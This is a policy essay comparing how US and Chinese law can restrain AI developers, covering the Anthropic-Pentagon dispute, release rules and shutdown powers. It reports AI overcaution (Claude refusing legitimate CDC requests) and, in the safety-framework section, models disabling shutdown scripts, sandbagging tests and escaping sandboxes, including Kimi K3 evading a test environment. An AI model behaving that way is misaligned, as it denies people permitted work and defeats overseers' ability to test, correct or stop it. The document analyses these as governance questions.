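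The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because section 3252 requires an adversary and the 2018 act doesn't. They are much less likely to both be right about retaliation, because they were judging the same officials' decisions in the same week. Party loyalty explains only some of the split. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

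### The case for the Pentagon

An officer who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know that it will work. Developers train habits into a model, and nobody can yet identify them all by examining its internal numbers. The Pentagon's lawyers told Lin that a company with strong moral views about war might train a new version to hold back in some situations, and that the military might not notice until it mattered. Judges took this concern seriously at the May hearing, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September the majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

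A smaller case of this had already occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public-health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the evidence before Lin suggested malice. But the incident shows that an honest supplier can deliver a model that refuses a legitimate request, and on a battlefield there may be no time to contact the supplier.

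The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. The argument is awkward for people who base the case for American stewardship on elections, because Anthropic was asking an elected government to accept a limit set by a company.

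These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, but weaker reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk, and they do not justify forbidding every defence contractor to trade with it. Hegseth's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed that ban. They also conceded to the Northern District of California that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before use. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

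The government later addressed its main worry more narrowly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that a presidential memo in June required every supplier to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. The rule treats all suppliers alike and punishes nobody for speaking to journalists. Lin faulted Hegseth for failing to discuss milder measures of this kind.

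Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, given what Trump and Hegseth wrote that afternoon. But the D.C. Circuit majority could accept much of it and still hold that the refusal of the contract terms gave Hegseth sufficient reason. Judges who want to defer to the executive on security can usually find a lawful reason alongside the unlawful one, which limits how much courts can constrain a commander-in-chief.

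### What the rulings were worth

Neither court ordered the Pentagon to respect the two limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier, and she let it end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Her ruling protects a company from punishment for arguing in public, but Americans whom the military might want to watch still have to rely on surveillance laws that Anthropic considers out of date.

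The courts also moved more slowly than the Pentagon. Lin's August ruling came six months to the day after Trump's order, which had set a six-month phase-out. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to finish that month. If Anthropic eventually wins, it will be able to compete for such work again, but other companies will already be doing it.

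The D.C. Circuit accepted in April that Anthropic could not recover its losses if it won, and therefore counted them as irreparable. Anthropic had told Lin that the measures, if they stood in full, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions a year replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

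Anthropic survived the dispute easily. The D.C. Circuit judges noted that it had won the company admirers, and quoted Amodei telling his staff that Claude was now second in the App Store. The right to sue is most useful to companies that can afford to wait for a ruling, and few suppliers could have done so. A start-up that depended on one Pentagon contract might have gone bankrupt before Judge Lin's August ruling, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment.

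The case is not over, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the whole D.C. Circuit to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, showed no decision on the request when it was last updated on 16 November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal in the California case.

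For now, American law binds the government in its dealings with an AI company, but only loosely. The government did not try to continue its wider boycott in defiance of Lin's injunction. Anthropic could criticise the president, sue his administration and win part of its case while doing business with other agencies. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did 149 former judges. But the executive got its way on how the military may use AI, the issue that started the dispute.

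### Licences, registration and a blocked sale

Both governments also restricted the spread of AI models in 2026, and here the contrast is less favourable to the United States. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences, and the company had to suspend two models. Constantin reports that developers in India lost access to them overnight. The standoff lasted about two weeks, nearly as long as Lin took to issue her emergency injunction in March.

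Anthropic would have had a weaker case against this letter than against the Pentagon's designation. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. Lin had used that general law to strike down Hegseth's designation as arbitrary. A company that receives an export letter can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or had no power to send it, but not that they lacked good reasons.

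China issued Announcement No. 48 in October. Officials opened a draft to public comment but made registration compulsory immediately. By Lon Fuller's requirements for law, this was in some ways better than a letter to one company, because officials published it and any developer could read what they were planning. A letter gives the company's rivals no guidance, and officials can send and withdraw it privately.

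Comments on draft Chinese rules sometimes change them. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration softened its rules on generative AI after companies and scholars objected to the first version. But the October consultation could not stop the registration duty, because companies had to register before officials had read the comments. Comments could influence the rest of the scheme only if officials chose to take them into account.

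China's order against Meta's purchase of Manus reached further, to a company that had already moved its base abroad. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer for their user. Its founders started the company in China and moved its base to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced at the end of that year that it would buy Manus, and in 2026 Chinese authorities issued an order against the purchase.

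A US president can also block a foreign takeover of an American business, and Congress has barred courts from reviewing that decision. But courts can still review whether the process was fair. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

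The same court did something similar in August 2026 for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The judges ruled that Hesai had a right to be heard, but left it on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered. The Northern District of California relied on that ruling when it decided that Anthropic too deserved notice. Yet five weeks after the Hesai ruling, as Anthropic complains in its petition, the September panel let the Pentagon act against an American company without a prior hearing.

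### Suing the state in China

Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, in force since 1990, a company can ask a court to annul a fine, a refused licence or another specific decision by a government agency. The grounds include lack of evidence, breach of procedure and abuse of power. In 2014 the legislature added another ground, that the decision is "manifestly improper". On paper, a Chinese company could make several of the arguments that Lin accepted, though not the one about free speech.

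The exclusions keep most of the disputes that matter for advanced AI out of court. Courts may not hear cases about acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. They also may not hear a direct challenge to a rule or order of general application, so a developer could not sue to have Announcement No. 48 annulled. If an agency applied the announcement to the developer, the developer could sue over that decision and ask the court to examine the announcement too. If the court found the announcement unlawful, it could refuse to rely on it and advise the agency to change it, but could not strike it down.

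Other statutes make the government's own decision final. A company denied a licence under the Export Control Law of 2020 can ask for an administrative review, but the result of that review is final. Under the Foreign Investment Law of 2019, a national-security review decision is final as soon as it is made, so the parties to a blocked deal like the Manus purchase cannot challenge it in court. These provisions resemble the American ones on exports and foreign takeovers. The main difference is that American courts still hear constitutional claims when Congress has barred ordinary judicial review, while Chinese courts do not decide constitutional claims against the state.

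A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would face a further obstacle because its dispute would be with the People's Liberation Army. The Administrative Litigation Law allows suits against government agencies, but the army is not one. It answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations and citizens to support and assist the state's intelligence work. How often officials invoke that duty with AI developers is unclear, but a company that refused would be under a legal duty to help, whereas Anthropic had a contract that the Pentagon had signed.

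In practice, large Chinese technology companies rarely fight the central government in court. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks, the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. In April 2021, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, then about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Alibaba said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity", and it did not sue. The regulator had a respectable case, so Alibaba's lawyers may have expected to lose. Even a company that expected to win, though, would have to ask judges appointed by the Party to overrule officials who take direction from it.

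Chinese developers may also resist in ways that outsiders cannot see. An executive who persuades a general to drop a request has good reason to keep quiet about it, so the lack of any public Chinese dispute like Anthropic's doesn't prove that Chinese companies always obey. But it does mean that a refusal in China depends on the goodwill of the officials who receive it. The United States still has a clear advantage, even after the September ruling, because its government has to give reasons to a judge who may reject them.

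### The next supplier

It is less clear whether this advantage makes AI safer. At the meeting in February, Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon soon found another supplier. *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, written for Schneier on Security at the end of the week in which talks broke down, begins "OpenAI is in and Anthropic is out". Judged only by whether the military gets its AI, Anthropic's refusal achieved a few months' disruption.

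When one company refuses an order, the government can nearly always turn to another. Suppose three companies could do the work and each independently has an even chance of refusing. The government would then find at least one willing company seven times out of eight. Punishing the first company to refuse makes the others less likely to follow, because they see the consequences, while a court that protects it makes them more likely to. Legal protection therefore matters most as a way to help several companies refuse together. So few companies develop frontier AI that a joint refusal is at least possible, but it did not happen in February.

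Refusal can have an effect even when the work goes elsewhere. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for their own deal. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff that it was "safety theater", and outsiders have little means of checking. If the layer does have any force, Anthropic's refusal may have contributed, since the Pentagon accepted the layer in the same week that Anthropic's objections were widely reported. Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, also warned the Pentagon that the model could not yet do a particular job safely. A buyer who replaces the supplier still has that warning, as does everyone else who read about the dispute.

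A company's right to refuse government orders has some value in preventing accidents, as long as someone acts on the company's warning. It is less useful against abuse, because a leader who wants to spy on the public will choose a supplier that doesn't object. Amodei's argument about people who refuse to carry out repression also applies to companies, since a ruler who needs one AI system has to find only one willing company.

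The right also protects bad refusals. A developer that can sue the government over a surveillance clause can also sue over an order to halt a dangerous training run, and make the same complaints about haste, missing notice and weak evidence. Lin set aside Hegseth's designation partly because he had acted within days and had shown no emergency. Officials facing a real emergency might have to act just as quickly and with as little documentation, and would then depend on a judge to recognize that the emergency was real.

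## Whether the state can stop a dangerous developer

The second premise also requires that the law can restrain a company that is about to do something dangerous. This is one of the strongest arguments for China's system. Since 2023, Chinese officials have assessed chatbots before the public can use them, whereas no US statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model in the United States.

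### What a Chinese developer must do before release

China has no single AI law. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issue separate rules for particular technologies, and a company with a new chatbot has to satisfy several of them. The national legislature included a single AI law in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but officials have published no draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers.

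Ethics review can begin while a model is still in development. Under trial measures in effect since March 2026, organisations must set up internal ethics committees, which review most AI projects. Riskier projects may also need review by outside experts. These include systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI for settings where a failure could endanger people.

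The developer must also test the model's training data and answers. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the tests in 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard adopted most of them in 2025. The developer must check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. It must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, put a sample of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, but it may refuse no more than 5% of another set on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, so a developer cannot pass with a model that never discusses politics.

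The developer then submits its results and a description of its algorithm to the Cyberspace Administration for a security assessment and filing. Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires this of any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, counts 346 services that had filed by April 2025. The process can be quick. The search company Baidu released Ernie Bot 16 days after the measures took effect.

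Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material, both visibly and in the file's metadata, according to a mandatory national standard.

Officials can punish a company that breaks these rules and, in serious cases, order it to suspend the service. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against unfiled services, missing labels and false content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions against two well-known apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations. Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher who has written a book on Chinese AI, calls the release process intrusive but notes that its requirements are public, so companies can plan for them.

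### What the officials are looking for

Eight of the 31 risks in the content tests concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image. Nine concern discrimination, seven concern individual rights, including privacy, and five concern commercial misconduct. The other two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services such as medicine. None specifically covers whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, deceive its testers or resist a shutdown.

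The Chinese government does not seem to check new models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities either, one contributor wrote in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 discussion of how Beijing would handle a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Moonshot AI had just let anyone download the weights of Kimi K3, the numbers that make up the model, apparently without close official scrutiny. In August, K3 got around the restrictions of a closed environment where Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese authorities have started building a safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes its targets as problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

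Officials have written extensively about worse dangers, mostly in non-binding documents. TC260 issued the third version of its safety framework on 14 September 2026 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse in tests, or broke out of test environments and attacked real systems. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee and control. The framework's principles include early warning, emergency response and permanent human control, but it also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

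The 2024 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework already covered the risk that an AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control, and the risk that AI could help people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 version added measures such as kill switches, according to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

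Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework's latest version is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, similarly thought the 2025 version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

Binding law has been slow to follow. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, found that the AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new binding duties for developers, and that TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. Its next issue reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that loss of control was possible but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The closest thing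 to an operating rule is a set of guidelines on AI agents from May 2026, under which developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk.

China's binding rules therefore mostly protect political order, consumers and individual rights, while loss of control and biological weapons appear mainly in guidance. The Interim Measures also exempt research on models the public cannot use, so the officials who assess chatbots might never have seen a model that escaped from its developer during training. Ethics review does cover research, but the company's own committee usually conducts it.

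A defender of China's system can answer that it is easier to change what an inspection covers than to create an inspectorate. Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could add tests of cyber ability to the existing filing by writing new standards, without a new law. It could presumably do the same for biological weapons and deception. This is a strong reply, because officials already know who the developers are, receive their documents and can keep a product off the market. But they would still need people who could recognise a deceptive model, which reviewing political content does not teach, and they would have to examine models during training as well as before release.

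### Ant Group and the crackdown

Chinese officials have used their power against far larger companies than any AI start-up. In November 2020 they halted Ant Group's listing two days before its shares were due to start trading. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, a record for an initial public offering. The day before the halt, regulators had summoned Jack Ma and published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% on its own books, leaving banks and investors with nearly all the losses if borrowers defaulted.

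Regulators had good reason to worry about this, and had done so for years. But the timing, so soon after Ma's speech, suggests another motive. The forum essay *Local detours on a narrow path* cites the case as an example of regulators losing their independence when the political mood changes. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping personally made the decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether Ant's share sale would have gone ahead as planned if Ma had kept quiet.

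Over the next year, officials acted against much of the technology industry. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. It published its findings only a year later, when it fined Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. Later in July 2021, the government barred companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people.

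The campaign then faded. Regulators fined Ant about $1 billion in July 2023 and signalled that the main clean-up was over. In December 2023, a draft rule on spending in video games cut the market value of Chinese games companies by tens of billions of dollars in a day, and the authorities removed the draft from their website within weeks. In February 2025, Ma sat in the audience as Xi encouraged private entrepreneurs.

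Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explained these swings in *High Wire* (2024). China's leaders usually want growth, so regulators leave successful companies alone while problems build up. When the leaders signal that they have lost patience, agencies compete to show zeal, and neither courts nor companies can do much to restrain them. The agencies go too far, investors flee and growth suffers. The leaders then ask for leniency, and problems start to build up again.

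Zhang applied this account to AI in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She argued that the Interim Measures look strict but offer the public little protection, and that they mainly signal to the industry that the government supports it. She warned that the resulting delay in regulation could lead to accidents or even disasters. The pattern she describes can work for dangers that grow visibly over years, such as risky lending, because regulators can still act late. But if an AI system escaped control during a lenient phase, a severe crackdown six months later would not undo the damage.

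The Ant case still supports the rival argument on speed, since Ant obeyed at once. But when officials can stop any company with a phone call, executives have to watch the leadership's mood as closely as the published rules, and whether the state acts against a developer may depend more on its political connections than on how safe it is.

### California, New York and Washington

The binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

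California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The law is binding, whereas China's regulators have mostly left these dangers to guidance.

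A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and a report on each new model at release. It must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally. China's Interim Measures do not cover such models. The state's law also gives whistleblowers some protection.

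SB 53's weakness is enforcement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. China's 2021 fine against Alibaba was 4% of the company's domestic sales. SB 53 also gives no official the power to block a release or stop a training run. If a developer published a candid framework, followed it and concluded that its model was dangerous but worth releasing, it might not break the law.

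An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely and letting the attorney general ask a court to intervene before a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy lobbying by technology companies, saying it singled out large models whether or not they were used for anything risky.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. They dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law still requires developers to report safety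 incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California's usual deadline, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The federal government has put more effort into limiting state AI laws than into passing its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from them. An executive order cannot annul a state law, so those laws stand unless a judge or Congress overrides them.

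On 2 June 2026, after Mythos alarmed officials, Trump signed an order on advanced models. According to Hogue-Spears, it directs several agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. It also orders a classified test of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. It does not authorise compulsory licensing. A summary of a Caixin Global commentary comparing the two systems also notes that US federal policy avoids the filing and approval that China requires.

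In practice, developers have had less choice than "voluntary" suggests. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. It released the model widely on 9 July, after further testing. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", but after what happened to Anthropic, a developer had good reason to wait anyway. Hogue-Spears thinks China publishes its rules for release while Washington keeps "its legal deniability".

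| Rule | Binding? | Main concern | Can officials use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: security assessment and filing | Yes | Political and harmful content | Yes |
| China: labelling | Yes | Fake or misleading media | Mostly punishes afterwards |
| China: ethics review | Yes | Human welfare, fairness, control | Reviewers can withhold approval |
| China: Framework 3.0 | No | Broad, including loss of control | No |
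| California: SB 53 | Yes | Catastrophic risk | No |
| New York: RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | No |
| US: order of June 2026 | No | Cyber abilities | No, but companies may wait if asked |

A few members of Congress want to make federal testing of advanced AI compulsory. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing. A developer that released one without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. That same month Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would instead let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules for two years at a time, up to ten years in all. Either bill will lapse if Congress has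 not passed it when its term ends in early January 2027.

Courts in both countries can also make a developer pay damages after someone is harmed. As Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's Supreme People's Court recently took a fault-based approach to generative AI software, under which harm alone does not make the provider liable. Lawsuits may encourage developers to take care, but they cannot compensate for a disaster that kills the claimants or bankrupts the developer.

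### Driverless cars and cryptography

A California case from late 2026 shows how much a permit system matters. In November, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said nobody had been hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets.

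California could act quickly because legislators had begun to build the permit system in 2012, years before driverless taxis carried passengers. A company needs a permit from the state's motor-vehicle department, which can restrict, suspend or revoke it for safety reasons. The company can then demand a hearing. In October 2023 the department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, owned by General Motors, with immediate effect. One of Cruise's cars had dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the department said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

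Regulators with this much power can also be too strict. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that figure holds on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. But the ban was narrow, and Waymo knew whom to persuade to lift it.

The NSA had nothing comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), The New York Times reported in early December that the agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had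 restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. They did not announce a pause.

If the report is accurate, the government relied on persuasion when it thought national security was at stake. Outsiders don't know whether the companies agreed, what would happen if they refused, who would decide when the pause was over, or whether Google had received the same request. The NSA faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when academics started publishing cryptography research that it would have preferred to keep secret. That led to a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication.

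A licence for research would also be harder to defend in court than a licence for cars, because American judges treat much scientific work as protected speech. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges in California held that the government violated the First Amendment by licensing encryption code, though the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Congress could probably regulate a training run more easily than a mathematical paper, because a training run is an industrial process that occupies a large datacentre for months.

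China's permit system would not have covered the cryptography research either, because the Interim Measures exclude work that the public cannot use. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, said its new M4 model had broken modern encryption schemes in tests, and it released the model with some abilities held back. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Beijing researcher who called such restrictions "self-initiated". The public evidence suggests that the company decided what was safe to release, though officials may have been involved in private.

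### Halting a training run tomorrow

In another version of the earlier example, a half-trained model has begun to hide its abilities from its testers, and the developer refuses to stop training it. Chinese officials could probably end the run overnight. Their published AI rules give them no obvious authority over an unreleased model, but they could appeal to the ethics measures or broad security statutes, or simply summon the chief executive. According to ChinaTalk, developers already talk to regulators regularly and informally, and expect trouble if they surprise them. An executive who remembered what happened to Ant and Didi would be unlikely to ask for the legal basis. If one did, officials could have the state-owned power company cut off the developer's electricity.

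An American president would find it harder to stop a developer. Neither SB 53 nor the June order includes a power to do so. Export controls could bar foreign nationals from working on the model, which would remove much of a typical developer's research staff, but the American staff could carry on. Lawyers would have to stretch the Defense Production Act to cover an order to stop. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

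American judges can act quickly when a statute supports the government. In March 1979 a federal judge used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. No comparable law covers AI. The president's best hope would be for the developer to give in, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6. A company that fought in court might continue training its model for days or weeks during the case, and it might win.

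China thus has more power to stop a training run, though this advantage comes from state capacity and owes little to law. It also matters little unless officials use it. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and AI Safety in China reported in September that the regulator had flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI-assisted biology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in Sinica's *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, sees a willingness in Beijing to slow model releases. These are signs that officials take the danger seriously, but they concern releases more than training.

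Hogue-Spears finds little evidence that Beijing would halt development, and expects it to keep building powerful models while limiting who can use them. ChinaTalk's four contributors broadly agreed. Three gave odds of 45% or more that the first Chinese model like Mythos would go to ministries and trusted companies before the public. The fourth thought the state would most likely keep the best version secret. None of their scenarios had officials ending a model's development because it was dangerous. One contributor suggested that officials might not do so because most of the experts who could explain the danger to the leadership have a stake in the AI industry.

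The American record is slightly better than American law would suggest. In June 2026 the US government forced two leading models offline within days of their release, and there is no public case of China doing the same because of a model's dangerous abilities. The comparison is a little unfair to China, because no Chinese model had matched Mythos by then and Chinese officials had less reason to act. The US government was also mainly trying to keep foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic could keep developing them.

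On present evidence, China could stop a dangerous training run immediately but probably would not try unless the danger threatened the Party or had already become obvious. The United States might try, but it would need the developer's consent or a legal argument that no court has tested. Congress could remove much of this disadvantage by passing an emergency shutdown statute like the one described earlier. China could make better use of its power by testing unreleased models for deception and weapons knowledge. Neither had done so by early December 2026.

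## Whether accidents and warnings come to light

A government can stop a dangerous training run only if it learns that the run is dangerous. The third premise, that binding powerful people makes disaster less likely, therefore depends partly on whether news of problems reaches people who can act on it. An engineer who sees a model cheat on a test has to tell a manager, and the manager has to tell someone with the power to intervene. If either keeps quiet, outsiders have to find out some other way. Many defenders of American stewardship think problems are much more likely to stay hidden in China.

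### The Chernobyl comparison

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, makes the best-known case for this view. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that the Communist Party is rushing to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that it censors news of disasters so thoroughly that the public neither learns to fear new technology nor demands better rules. They call this "disaster amnesia". They also argue that local officials hide accidents from their superiors to protect their careers, which lets small accidents grow into large ones. Drexel made the argument again with Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which warns of an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China".

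The point about haste has little to do with institutions. Drexel and Kelley think challengers take more risks than established leaders, but that would apply equally to a democracy in second place. Their evidence for amnesia is also thin. They cite an Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. But 71% of Indians in the same survey agreed, though Indian newspapers report disasters freely. Fast economic growth could explain the optimism in both countries.

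Chernobyl, their leading precedent, is better evidence. The reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, during what the Carnegie Endowment describes as a routine safety exercise, and the clean-up and compensation have cost nearly a trillion dollars. Secrecy helped cause the accident and made it worse. In tests at another plant in 1983, Soviet engineers had seen that lowering the control rods, which should shut down this type of reactor, could briefly raise its power. The designers did not fix the rods, and the Chernobyl operators' instructions contained no proper warning, as the International Atomic Energy Agency recounted in *INSAG-7* (1992). Moscow admitted the accident two days after the explosion, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

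American engineers had made a similar mistake a few years earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers. The company still had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same error and part of the core melted.

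The two countries differed more in what they did next. Within seven months of the American accident, a presidential commission had published an account of the ignored warnings, and American utilities soon set up an institute to share reports of such incidents. Soviet officials put most of the blame on the Chernobyl operators, and a full account of the design flaws did not appear for more than five years. Openness did little to prevent the American accident, but it made a repeat less likely. For AI, this benefit of openness is reassuring only if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from.

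Publicity doesn't guarantee reform either. Drexel and Kelley cite the 2023 derailment of a train carrying toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, as an example of Americans learning from disaster. Senators introduced a federal rail-safety bill within weeks, but it never passed in that Congress. Drexel and Kelley say China learned little from the 2011 high-speed train collision near Wenzhou, because officials buried some of the wreckage. Yet the government also slowed the trains and punished dozens of officials, and no passenger died in a crash on the high-speed network for more than a decade afterwards.

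### Wuhan in the winter of 2019

The first weeks of COVID-19 are a closer precedent because they took place in China under Xi. Officials had concealed SARS, a related disease, for about four months in 2002 and 2003. China then spent $850 million on public-health systems meant to prevent another cover-up, according to Drexel and Kelley. One of these let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing by computer. The New York Times found that in December 2019, Wuhan's hospitals deferred to local health officials instead of using it (*China Created a Fail-Safe System to Track Contagions. It Failed.*, 2020).

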